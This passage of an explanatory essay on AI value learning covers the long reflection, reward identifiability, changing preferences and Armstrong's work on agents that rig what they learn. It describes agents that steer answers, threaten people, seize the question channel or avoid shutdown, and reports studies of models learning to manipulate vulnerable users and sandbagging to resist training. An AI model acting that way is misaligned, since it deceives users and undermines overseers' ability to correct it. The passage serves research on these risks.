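If waiting does little harm, a very long delay may be worthwhile. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage of *The Precipice* in which the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that once humanity has made itself safe from existential risk, it should take its time to decide which future would be best. He called this the Long Reflection. MacAskill, who has promoted the idea with him, has imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, and at one point suggested a million years. He argues that this is very little time compared with the billions of years that might follow. AI systems would supply arguments and people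 would make the judgements, at least at first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless simply to tell the AIs to find out what is right and do it.

Critics doubt that people could reach the starting point of a long reflection without deciding much of its outcome. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* gives the objection that removing nearly all existential risk would take large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space colonization and cognitive enhancement, the kind the reflection is meant to settle. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* makes the same objection to any new geopolitical order that reduced the risk from weapons, pandemics or AI. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, the economist says he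 would prefer an unconstrained future of emulated human brains to an eternal reflection.

Somebody also has to enforce the wait, and Bostrom considers three ways to do it. A developer with a technological lead could use it to take precautions, but only until a competitor catches up, and he thinks current leads are a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban would move the work to covert programmes and uncooperative states unless it were tightly enforced. In that case it might never end, because each generation of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant actor could keep postponing the decision, and a sovereign AI with unfinished values might do the same.

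The reflection may not produce agreement either. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), his essay with Fin Moorhouse for the research organization Forethought, gives reasons for doubt. Present agreement may result largely from social pressure. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, for example, but the Church's president announced a revelation against it in 1890 under pressure from the US government. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more, like walkers who leave the same spot in different directions. Advanced technology could widen these differences, since some people might alter their own minds or rely on differently trained AI advisers. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is more likely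 to come from partial agreement followed by trade and compromise.

### What happens in the meantime

An AI that holds back lets others act instead. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises Ord's view that when progress is steady, a laboratory one year behind stays about one year behind. If AI systems began to improve themselves, the first laboratory to reach that point could gain many years' worth of progress on the rest. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, once people can see the danger in existing systems. Until they do, a cautious developer may lose its lead to a less cautious one.

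A lead of this kind could become permanent. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or company that claimed the solar system's unowned resources could gain roughly a billion times the energy that reaches Earth from the sun, and outgrow its rivals without a war. The essay suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement to keep options open. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that particular values, institutions and distributions of power can become locked in even if humanity survives. A steward that guarded only against extinction could therefore finish learning what people value after someone else had already fixed the outcome.

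Other dangers continue as well. Bostrom notes that a pause prolongs people's exposure to existing AI and to risks that a more advanced system could help to reduce. Hardware may also improve during the pause, so that progress is more abrupt when it ends. The steward therefore has no neutral option. If it stops a rival, it uses its authority on the basis of provisional values, and if it does nothing, it lets the rival's values prevail. (Critics of the precautionary principle make a similar complaint, that every option carries some risk the principle would forbid.)

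### Whether survival keeps options open

Someone uncertain about values still seems to have a good reason to prevent extinction. Extinction can't be reversed, but if humanity survives, later and wiser people can decide what to do, and they could even decide not to settle space. MacAskill gives this argument for reducing extinction risk in addition to the one based on the value of future lives.

Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral views that give priority to preventing suffering, thinks people have overrated the option value argument for survival. The argument counts on thoughtful, cooperative people controlling the future, and such people would avoid most of the bad outcomes anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from events passing a point of no return, after which compassionate people no longer have control. If a moral view gives +10 to a future in which people choose carefully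 and −20 to one in which nobody careful is in charge, then on that view survival is better than extinction only if the first future is more than twice as likely as the second. Gloor accepts that survival has some option value, partly because later people will know more, but he thinks this is an important consideration only for someone who gives a fairly large probability to views on which good futures matter a great deal.

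The chance that later people choose well also matters to those who expect the future to be good on balance. MacAskill once estimated that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is less than 1% of what it could be. After considering the arguments about convergence and compromise, he raised this to between 5% and 10%. Even on the higher estimate, surviving secures only a small part of what is possible, and the rest depends on how people decide.

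### Goals that many value systems share

An agent that doesn't know the right destination may still know which steps would help it reach most of the possible ones. MacAskill calls a society in this position a viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines the term as an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one version of it. MacAskill compares such a society to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but know that higher ground would give them a better view.

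The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests a similar list for societies, though he calls it provisional. It includes scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low catastrophic risk. It also includes material abundance, but an AI that gathers resources for later use raises problems of its own. He adds conditions that would help people choose well, such as a wide range of possible futures and collective decision-making in which better arguments tend to win.

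These goals may be most useful early on. Forethought's essay on convergence points out that people who think well-being consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases. If each group had the power to pursue its aim to the limit, the first might choose undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which the second would regard as a loss. So an agent with provisional values can rely on shared goals while there is disease to cure and war to prevent, but should rely on them less as its plans approach the point where accounts of value disagree.

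The shared goals can conflict even early on. MacAskill asks whether society should speed up AI to cure disease sooner or slow down to become wiser and safer. A patient with a year to live and someone who thinks mainly about people not yet born could share every goal on his list and still give opposite answers.

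## Whether learning human values can ever be finished

The steward in the wetland example gained by waiting because a survey could help it tell its two hypotheses apart. Sometimes, though, several accounts of what people value predict exactly the same evidence, so waiting for more evidence doesn't help. People may also not yet know what they want, or their wants may change while the learner watches.

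### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the basic difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. One of these functions gives zero reward to everything. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal for that function, so it always fits. To choose among the functions, Ng and Russell suggested heuristics that favour the one on which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. This produces a usable answer, but the observed behaviour gives no reason to think it is the right one.

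Not all of this ambiguity matters. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences each kind of evidence leaves open, even when the learner has an unlimited amount of it. They treat a source of evidence as a function $f$ of the true reward function $R^*$. The learner sees $f(R^*)$ and may settle on any $R'$ that would have produced the same data. If it wants the reward function in order to compute something else, $g$, such as the best policy, the ambiguity is harmless when

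$$f(R') = f(R^*) \implies g(R') = g(R^*)$$

In other words, the learner need not know which function is true if all the functions that fit lead to the same result.

One difference that often remains is called potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor for each step. Each state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so over a whole course of events everything cancels except the starting state's number. In any environment, the policy that was best before the change is therefore still best.

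Another difference, which Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, is more dangerous. When an action has several possible outcomes, raising the reward for one and lowering it for another can leave the average unchanged. Someone who chooses by average reward will behave identically under both sets of rewards.

| Unlimited evidence of this kind | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
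|---|---|---|
| The best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Choices with random mistakes, rarer when they cost more | Potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution | Yes |
| An exact total score for every whole course of events | Some potential shaping, and rewards for steps nobody can reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of events | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
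| Noise-free comparisons between any two stretches of events | Impossible steps, the scale of the rewards, and sometimes much more | Not always |

Noisy answers do better than noise-free ones in the last two rows because people in this model make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so their mistakes reveal the size of the gap. On one setting of the model, a person who picks the better option 73% of the time sees a gap of 1, and a person who picks it 88% of the time sees a gap of 2. Someone who never errs reveals only the order of the options. Suppose people always rank a good harvest above a fair one, and a fair one above none. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 fit those rankings, and so do 10, 2 and 0. A certain fair harvest is better than an even chance of a good one or none on the first set of scores (2 against 1.5), but worse on the second (2 against 5).

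The advantage of noisy answers depends on people making mistakes in exactly the assumed way. All the results in the table also assume unlimited data, but real learners have little.

### Two reward functions and a sluice gate

Suppose the residents near the wetland decide each spring whether to open a sluice gate. If they open it, the river floods either the reed beds or the hay meadows, with equal probability. They open it every year, and two reward functions explain why:

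| | "Reeds" function | "Hay" function |
|---|---|---|
| Gate stays shut | 3 | 3 |
| Reed beds flood | 10 | −10 |
| Meadows flood | 0 | 20 |
| Average with the gate open | 5 | 5 |

The average for opening the gate is 5 under both functions, so a steward could watch a thousand springs without learning which one is right. Occasional mistakes wouldn't help either, because their frequency depends on the gap between 5 and 3, which is the same under both. The steward doesn't need to know which function is right as long as it only has to decide about the gate.

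If the steward can dig a channel that always sends the water to the reed beds, the channel is worth 10 under Reeds and −10 under Hay. The residents' choices fit any value for the channel. If the reed flood has a reward of $x$ and the meadow flood has a reward of $10 - x$, the average with the gate open is still 5, but the channel is worth $x$.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the new environment changes the effects of an action. Then for any average reward, some reward function fits all the old evidence and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The theorem covers any evidence that depends only on the average value of actions, including the choices people make. Even a small change in the environment is enough. A channel that raised the chance of a reed flood from 50% to 60% would be worth 6 under Reeds and 2 under Hay, which is less than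 leaving the gate shut. The result requires that rewards depend on where an action leads, and it allows rewards of any size. If designers could limit the size of rewards, a small change in the environment could alter an action's value only by a limited amount.

In this case the steward can ask the residents whether they preferred the years when the reeds flooded or the years when the meadows did. Their answer would distinguish Reeds from Hay. Skalse and colleagues show that combining sources of evidence with different blind spots always reduces the ambiguity, but that most sources have similar blind spots when the environment stays the same. Watching people in several environments could help more. For example, a village upstream whose gate usually flooded the reeds would give the steward evidence that these residents can't.

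However, a question about what someone values has to be about the right feature. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give the example of a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. A person compares two routes, and the answer rules out reward functions on which walking over the rug is good. It gives no information about whether reaching the goal is good, because both routes reach it. A demonstration rules out more, since the person could have shown a route that missed the goal and didn't. But then the robot has to guess which routes the person was choosing from, and a wrong guess may lead it to the wrong reward function.

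Questions about past events also can't cover events that have never been possible. An AI with a lot of authority would often make such events possible, and a permanent change to the wetland might be one of them. The steward could describe the change and ask people what they think, but they would be judging the steward's description.

### Preferences and irrationality

So far the steward has known how the residents' choices relate to what they value. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the true relationship is so complex that a simple model is unlikely to capture it fully. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* what a learner could infer without assuming anything about this relationship.

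They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The person's policy is then $\pi = p(R)$. They assume the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, so it already knows what the person would do in every situation, and ask whether it can work out $p$ and $R$.

Learning human values can never be finished, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. A resident who always votes against a solar farm may treasure the local wetland and vote sensibly to protect it. She may want the solar farm and reliably do the opposite of what would get it. She may want nothing and vote out of reflex, or care only about the act of voting no. All of these explanations fit her votes, and they also fit anything she might say about why she votes that way, since speaking is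 behaviour too.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. So if an agent acting on a person's behalf can't rule out any reward function, it can't rule out regret that large.

Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to settle such problems, doesn't single out the sensible one here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The explanation that she wants nothing and simply follows her policy adds very little to that policy, so it is nearly as simple as an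 explanation can be. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes only a short addition to the program. So if the sensible explanation is that she treasures the wetland, the explanation that she hates it and always acts against her own wishes is about equally simple.

They prove these points for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones, because it would have to state how strongly each bias acts on each decision. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational.

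More evidence can settle the sluice gate case but not this one, because the observer already knows everything the person would do. Yet people constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about preferences and rationality that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope a few simple ones would be enough for an AI to infer the rest.

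Even the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the resident who always votes against her own wishes, though not the one who cares only about voting no. The theorem therefore establishes that a value learner needs some assumptions, but it leaves open how many. Strong assumptions are risky too, because a learner with a wrong model of people can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

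### People who are still learning what they want

Even a learner with sound assumptions about human error can go wrong if people are still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone trying out different ways to arrange a desk. Its model extends the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts. In each round the human requests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another. The human sees the payout but the robot doesn't.

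If the human knows which arm is best and makes only random mistakes, a robot that pulls the arm the human has requested most often has a finite expected total loss, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail when the human is still learning. Suppose a resident usually walks by the river, which he rates at 5, and would rate a new boardwalk through the reeds at 8 on average. He tries the boardwalk once, in heavy rain, rates it 2 and never asks for it again. A robot that follows his most frequent request will keep taking him to the river forever. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot using this rule can get stuck on the worse arm when the human always picks what has seemed best so far.

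A better robot would take him back to the boardwalk from time to time. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can succeed by trying every arm repeatedly but less and less often, and otherwise following the human's most frequent request. If the human most often requests the arm with the best average so far, the pair will over time choose the best arm almost always.

They also found that people who choose badly can be easy to help. Suppose each payout is either a win or a loss, and a player repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. Alone, this player keeps leaving the best arm and so keeps losing reward. But each request reveals whether the last pull won, so a robot that knows the player's rule can do as well as a player who sees every payout and uses that information optimally. A robot that is wrong about how the player learns loses this advantage.

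The method relies on repeated trials, which are possible when a robot takes someone to a boardwalk but not when a steward builds over a wetland. The model also assumes that the average payouts never change, so the human has a fixed answer to discover.

### Preferences that change

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, drop the assumption that human preferences are fixed. In each round of their game, the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and then acts. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the two actions and the preference. The human's action therefore has to be useful in itself and also signal the preference to the assistant.

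They give learning algorithms for both players and compare the players' total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Over $T$ rounds, the total falls short of $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of that amount by an amount that grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so playing ten thousand times as many rounds cuts it to about a tenth, or to about a hundredth if the players agree on a code beforehand. No fast algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than $1 - 1/e$ unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

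An assistant of this kind learns how to respond to the human's signals, a skill that remains useful when the human's preferences change. It never reaches a final account of what the human values. For a task that repeats many times, value learning may not need to finish.

The conditions are hard to meet outside the model. The assistant sees the reward after every round, and the human has to follow a learning algorithm too. Each round also starts afresh, so no action can destroy later options. Most importantly, the preferences may change, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning to assist has fundamental limits if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. An AI that governs a region for years will influence what its residents come to want, so its situation is closer to this case, where the guarantee doesn't hold.

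### Safety only in the limit

Michael Cohen had earlier proved that a particular agent would eventually become "benign" under certain assumptions. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, he asks whether designers can hope for more. He supposes that someone has solved the problems above and built an agent that correctly recognises evidence about what people would value on reflection. Such an agent could presumably learn almost any utility function, depending on what it observed, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a tiny but positive probability of writing exactly that sequence. So nobody can claim that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

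Cohen thinks such an agent would probably still be safe in the limit, because the rate of flipped bits settles at a low level that a competent learner could handle. He isn't worried about cosmic rays and says he would accept the risk. He asks what kind of guarantee designers should aim for if they can't be certain that an agent will be safe for its whole lifetime.

One reader objected that an event can be possible and still have probability 0, like picking exactly 1 from the numbers between 0 and 1. That objection doesn't apply here, because the agent's memory holds a finite number of bits and the argument gives each bit a positive probability of flipping. The reader made a better point that as the agent gathers evidence, changing its mind should take more and more false data, so the danger shrinks with time.

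A guarantee about the limit is also weak because it allows any number of disasters before the limit. Another reader suggested asking for a bound like those in statistical learning theory. With such a bound, the agent's policy would be within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best one by some time $T$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The reader expected that value learning would have such bounds if Cohen's generous assumption held, though probably not in every kind of environment.

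### When to stop learning and act

If the agent will never be certain of the reward function, a rule for when to stop learning has to be based on its decisions. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) provides a precedent. Its algorithm learns from an expert's demonstrations and stops after a small number of rounds, with a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, though it may never recover that function. This is enough when there is an expert to match, but nobody has experience of running a region with the powers of a superintelligence.

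A steward could use a more general test. Let $C$ be the set of reward functions that it still takes seriously after all the evidence. For each function $R$ in $C$, let $V_R^*$ be the value of the best available option and $V_R(a)$ the value of action $a$. The steward may take action $a$ without learning more if

$$\max_{R \in C}\,\big[\,V_R^* - V_R(a)\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss that people are prepared to accept. Before the channel was possible, opening the sluice gate passed this test easily, because it was the best option under both Reeds and Hay. Once the channel is possible, opening the gate could lose 5 (under Reeds, where the channel is worth 10) and digging the channel could lose 15 (under Hay, where the gate is worth 5). With a tolerance of 6, the steward can go on opening the gate but must ask about the reeds and meadows before it digs.

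Learning thus stops separately for each decision, and the steward has to run the test again whenever it gains a new power. The test also needs a common scale for the losses, as Dewey's rule does. The true function may lie outside $C$, so the steward needs a limit $\delta$ on the probability of that, and this limit should be much lower for the wetland than for the gate.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits what the test can do. With no normative assumptions, $C$ contains every reward function, and no action can pass unless people tolerate at least half the worst possible loss. With strong assumptions, $C$ may be small but leave out the correct reward function. A cautious designer could run the test under several sets of assumptions and let the steward take only actions that pass under all of them. If an action fails, the steward should ask a question that could rule out some functions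 in $C$. If there is no such question, it must either average over the remaining functions or choose an action that does tolerably well under all of them.

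## How acting while learning can distort what is learned

A steward that asks the residents a question chooses who answers, when, and in what words, and it knows that some answers would be easier to act on. If it will pursue whatever goal the answer gives it, it may gain by steering the residents toward an easier one. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes this problem, in which an agent's present values partly determine the values it will learn. Designers can't avoid it by giving the agent no values until it has finished learning, because an agent without motives would have no reason to learn or to do anything else.

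Armstrong listed ways an agent could steer what it learns about people's values. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, ask leading questions or use ambiguous words. It could also exploit the way people respond to different examples. People tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it crushes one person and to pushing someone in front of it, though the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from examples could pick whichever version suits it. In extreme cases, it could threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own question.

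### Cake or death

In Armstrong's main example, an agent assigns 50% probability to each of two utility functions. One gives a point for every cake the agent bakes, and the other gives a point for every death it causes. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask its programmer which function is right, without penalty, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

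Without Dewey's rule, the agent values future outcomes using its current probabilities, so one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking is equally likely to lead to either outcome, so it is worth the average, 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Under Dewey's rule, the cake is worth 1 and the three deaths are worth 3, so asking is worth 2.

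Now suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 50% and three deaths are still worth 1.5. So it doesn't ask, and it causes three deaths, even though it judges the future by its future values. This happens because its probabilities change when it hears the answer but not when it predicts the answer. The discussion under *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, a later post on the example, compares this to a child who knows his mother would forbid him a cookie and so takes one without asking.

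The agent can also be too eager to ask what people value. For example, it might be able to either bake three cakes or cause one death, and think it equally likely that cakes or deaths are valuable. If it knew the programmer would say "cake", asking would have an expected value of 3, and not asking would have an expected value of 1.5. It would give up as much as 1.5 to hear the answer, and it would have a reason to avoid being shut down before hearing it.

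*Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* lets the agent choose whom to ask. Happy Harry always says "cake" and Gory Gertrude always says "death". The world contains 100 Harrys and one Gertrude, and the agent decides whether each of the next 1,000 people will be a Harry or a Gertrude. The agent finds it easier to cause deaths than to provide cake, so if it adopts whatever answer it gets, it would ask Gertrude. If its designers made it ask someone at random, it could first create 1,000 Gertrudes and then hear "death" about 91% of the time.

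Armstrong's remedy was a rule he called conservation of expected ethics. No action may change the probability that the agent expects to give to any account of value:

$$\mathbb{E}[P(U) \mid a] = P(U) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

An agent that is 50% sure people value cake can still ask a question that will move it to 0% or 100%, as long as it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. If it knows the answer would be "cake", it has to value only cake already, so it gains nothing by not asking.

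This rule has a gap. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are each 50% likely to be the right thing to make. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It plans to make three of the easier one, so it expects to make 1.5 of the right thing. A trusted person is about to tell it that the right option is the harder one. The news would leave cake and death at 50% each, so the rule lets the agent avoid hearing it, and the agent has a reason to do so because it would then expect to make only 1. Armstrong therefore required the rule to hold conditional on any fact, such as "cake is easy". He thought this might be too strong to be useful, and he didn't know how to build an agent that satisfied it.

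One proposed design makes an agent indifferent to changes in its values. Whenever the agent switches to a new utility function, its score is adjusted by a constant that cancels the expected gain or loss. If it expected 3 under the old function and expects 1 under the new one, it receives 2 in compensation. The agent therefore has no reason to steer the change, but it also has no reason to seek it. It would also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now.

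### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem more generally. In its model, a learning process is any rule that gives a probability to each reward function after a complete history of actions and observations. The agent maximises the reward it expects under the function it ends up with, much as under Dewey's rule. The paper's example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer of whichever parent they ask. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, so it gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives 1.

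A process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it expects to learn, on average:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

This condition has to hold from every point in the history. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process fails the test, because the child can choose its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask. If the child thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process passes, because each parent is equally likely to give either answer.

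A process is uninfluenceable if the agent learns its reward function only by learning what the world is like. Some rule must assign probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, independently of what the agent does, so that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The child with four equally likely combinations fails this test. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child becomes certain of "banker" if it asks its mother and of "doctor" if it asks its father. The test would therefore require both answers to be correct in the same world. If the child is sure that its parents agree, there is no such conflict, and asking either of them reveals which world it is in.

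Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse is not always true, but for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that leads to the same best behaviour. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child would see the same answers with the same probabilities as without the ghost, but the answer would be the ghost's opinion whichever parent the child asked.

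Without a fact like this, new evidence can easily make the learning process riggable. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and now thinks there is an 80% chance she would say "banker", while the chance for its father remains 50%. Asking her has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, compared with 5.5 for asking him, so the child can gain by choosing whom to ask. The ghost's diary would have changed the forecast for both parents equally.

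An agent can also manipulate an unriggable process without changing the reward function it learns on average. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white if a coin lands heads and as black if it lands tails, and that wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal so that it wants its own side to lose, but it can't change how its side is chosen. Either way, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested an analogy with measuring the effect of a treatment. Unriggability would mean that the agent's choice has no effect on the reward function on average, and uninfluenceability that it has no effect in any individual case.

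### What goes wrong in a riggable process

An agent with a riggable process may accept a certain loss on every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. A child who knows both answers in advance still asks her, because that gives it 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father would leave it with the doctor's function and a reward of 1. Yet asking the father scores better on both functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an agent to accept such a loss. They also prove that any riggable process would do so under some relabelling of its reward functions, which leaves the structure of the learning unchanged.

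They then trained agents on a small grid. The money is one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Before asking either parent, an agent assigns a 50% probability to each career. They count the mother's answer as correct and compare an ordinary learner, which believes the first parent it meets, with one that pursues whichever career the mother would name.

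| What the agent expects | What the ordinary learner does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the agent that aims at her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

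In the first row, the agent makes a trip to hear something it already knows. In the second, it refuses to ask because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. In the third, where the process is unriggable, it asks the wrong parent because that saves two steps.

Riggable processes can look like sensible designs. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the 2020 paper, describes an agent facing two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. The agent will adopt the truthful guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard that is. If it is 98% sure, expects that guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide, it can gain by never inquiring further, or by taking control of the guard first.

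### Treating values as facts

An uninfluenceable learner can choose which evidence to gather, but it can't expect the evidence to favour the goal it would find easiest. For example, suppose the wetland steward assigns 60% probability to hypothesis A (people want cheap power) and can ask residents a leading question. They will say yes to the solar farm with probability 95% under A and 90% under B. If the steward knows these probabilities, a yes raises its probability for A only to about 61%. The question is worth 13.8 to the steward, compared with 38.4 for the neutral survey that is right 80% of the time, so it prefers the survey.

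Suppose instead that the steward correctly predicts a 93% chance of a yes but interprets a yes as if it came from the neutral survey. A yes would then raise its probability for A to 86%, at which building seems worth 68.6. It therefore values the leading question at 0.93 × 68.6, or about 63.8, and asks it. By the original probabilities, asking it and building after a yes is still worth only 13.8.

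The debate under Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) concerned the mismatch between predicting an answer and interpreting it. The post argues that even an agent in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a kind of assistance game, could force a person to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to satisfy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he couldn't construct a Bayesian agent that would do this. If the agent believes its actions can sway people's answers, it will discount the answers it has swayed, and if it believes they can't, it has no reason to try.

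Another reader, jessicata, tested this with the example of an AI that could give someone heroin. The AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin, making the dose worth 5, and a 60% chance that the person dislikes it, making the dose worth −5. It also believes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. The dose has an expected value of −1 and yields no extra information, so the AI refrains. That decision depends on a false forecast, since a person who has had heroin may well ask for more. She asked whether Armstrong's worry was that the AI would replace such a model once its predictions failed.

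Armstrong answered that the AI needs one model to predict behaviour and another to interpret it. Christiano thought this was an odd design and that an agent should use one model for both. His argument holds for an agent with a single model. But Armstrong and Mindermann's later theorem suggests why designers might end up with two, since data alone can correct only the predictions.

The guarantee therefore relies on a prior that treats people's values as settled before the agent's first action, describes how the agent's questions and threats would change what people say, and includes sound normative assumptions. If the prior is wrong on any of these points, the agent may be formally uninfluenceable and still learn the wrong thing.

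Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of preventing rigging. A learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to get much right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If people can't modify the process while it runs, the agent is harder to correct when the original rule turns out to be mistaken.

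They offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the message itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, its own message gives it no evidence about that reward. A steward could similarly aim at what the residents would have chosen without it. But it would have to work out the result of a vote that never took place, and those residents would not know about any options it had discovered.

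Uninfluenceability also protects only the learning process. One reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does affects whether that function is the right one, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong reason to give the teacher drugs that make them smile. The reader thought the approach was probably a dead end without further constraints.

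### When the feedback can change

If an AI changes what people want, a prior that treats their values as settled is false. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models preferences that change over time, partly because of the AI. It shows that methods that assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. It also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for change, and finds that each either leans towards causing undesirable influence or is too averse to risk. An AI that refused to affect anyone's preferences could hardly build or preserve anything, since people come to like or dislike what they live with.

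Trained systems can learn to influence their feedback even if they don't explicitly represent uncertainty about values. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to detect from average behaviour. These models were trained to maximise approval itself. A value learner is supposed to treat approval as evidence of what people value, but it has the same incentive to manipulate people if it takes every approval at face value.

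Models can also steer their training more deliberately, at least when researchers have prepared them to do so. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to resist reinforcement learning could influence the outcome of their own training, though they did so by holding back on tasks rather than by swaying human feedback.

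## Rules that keep future options open

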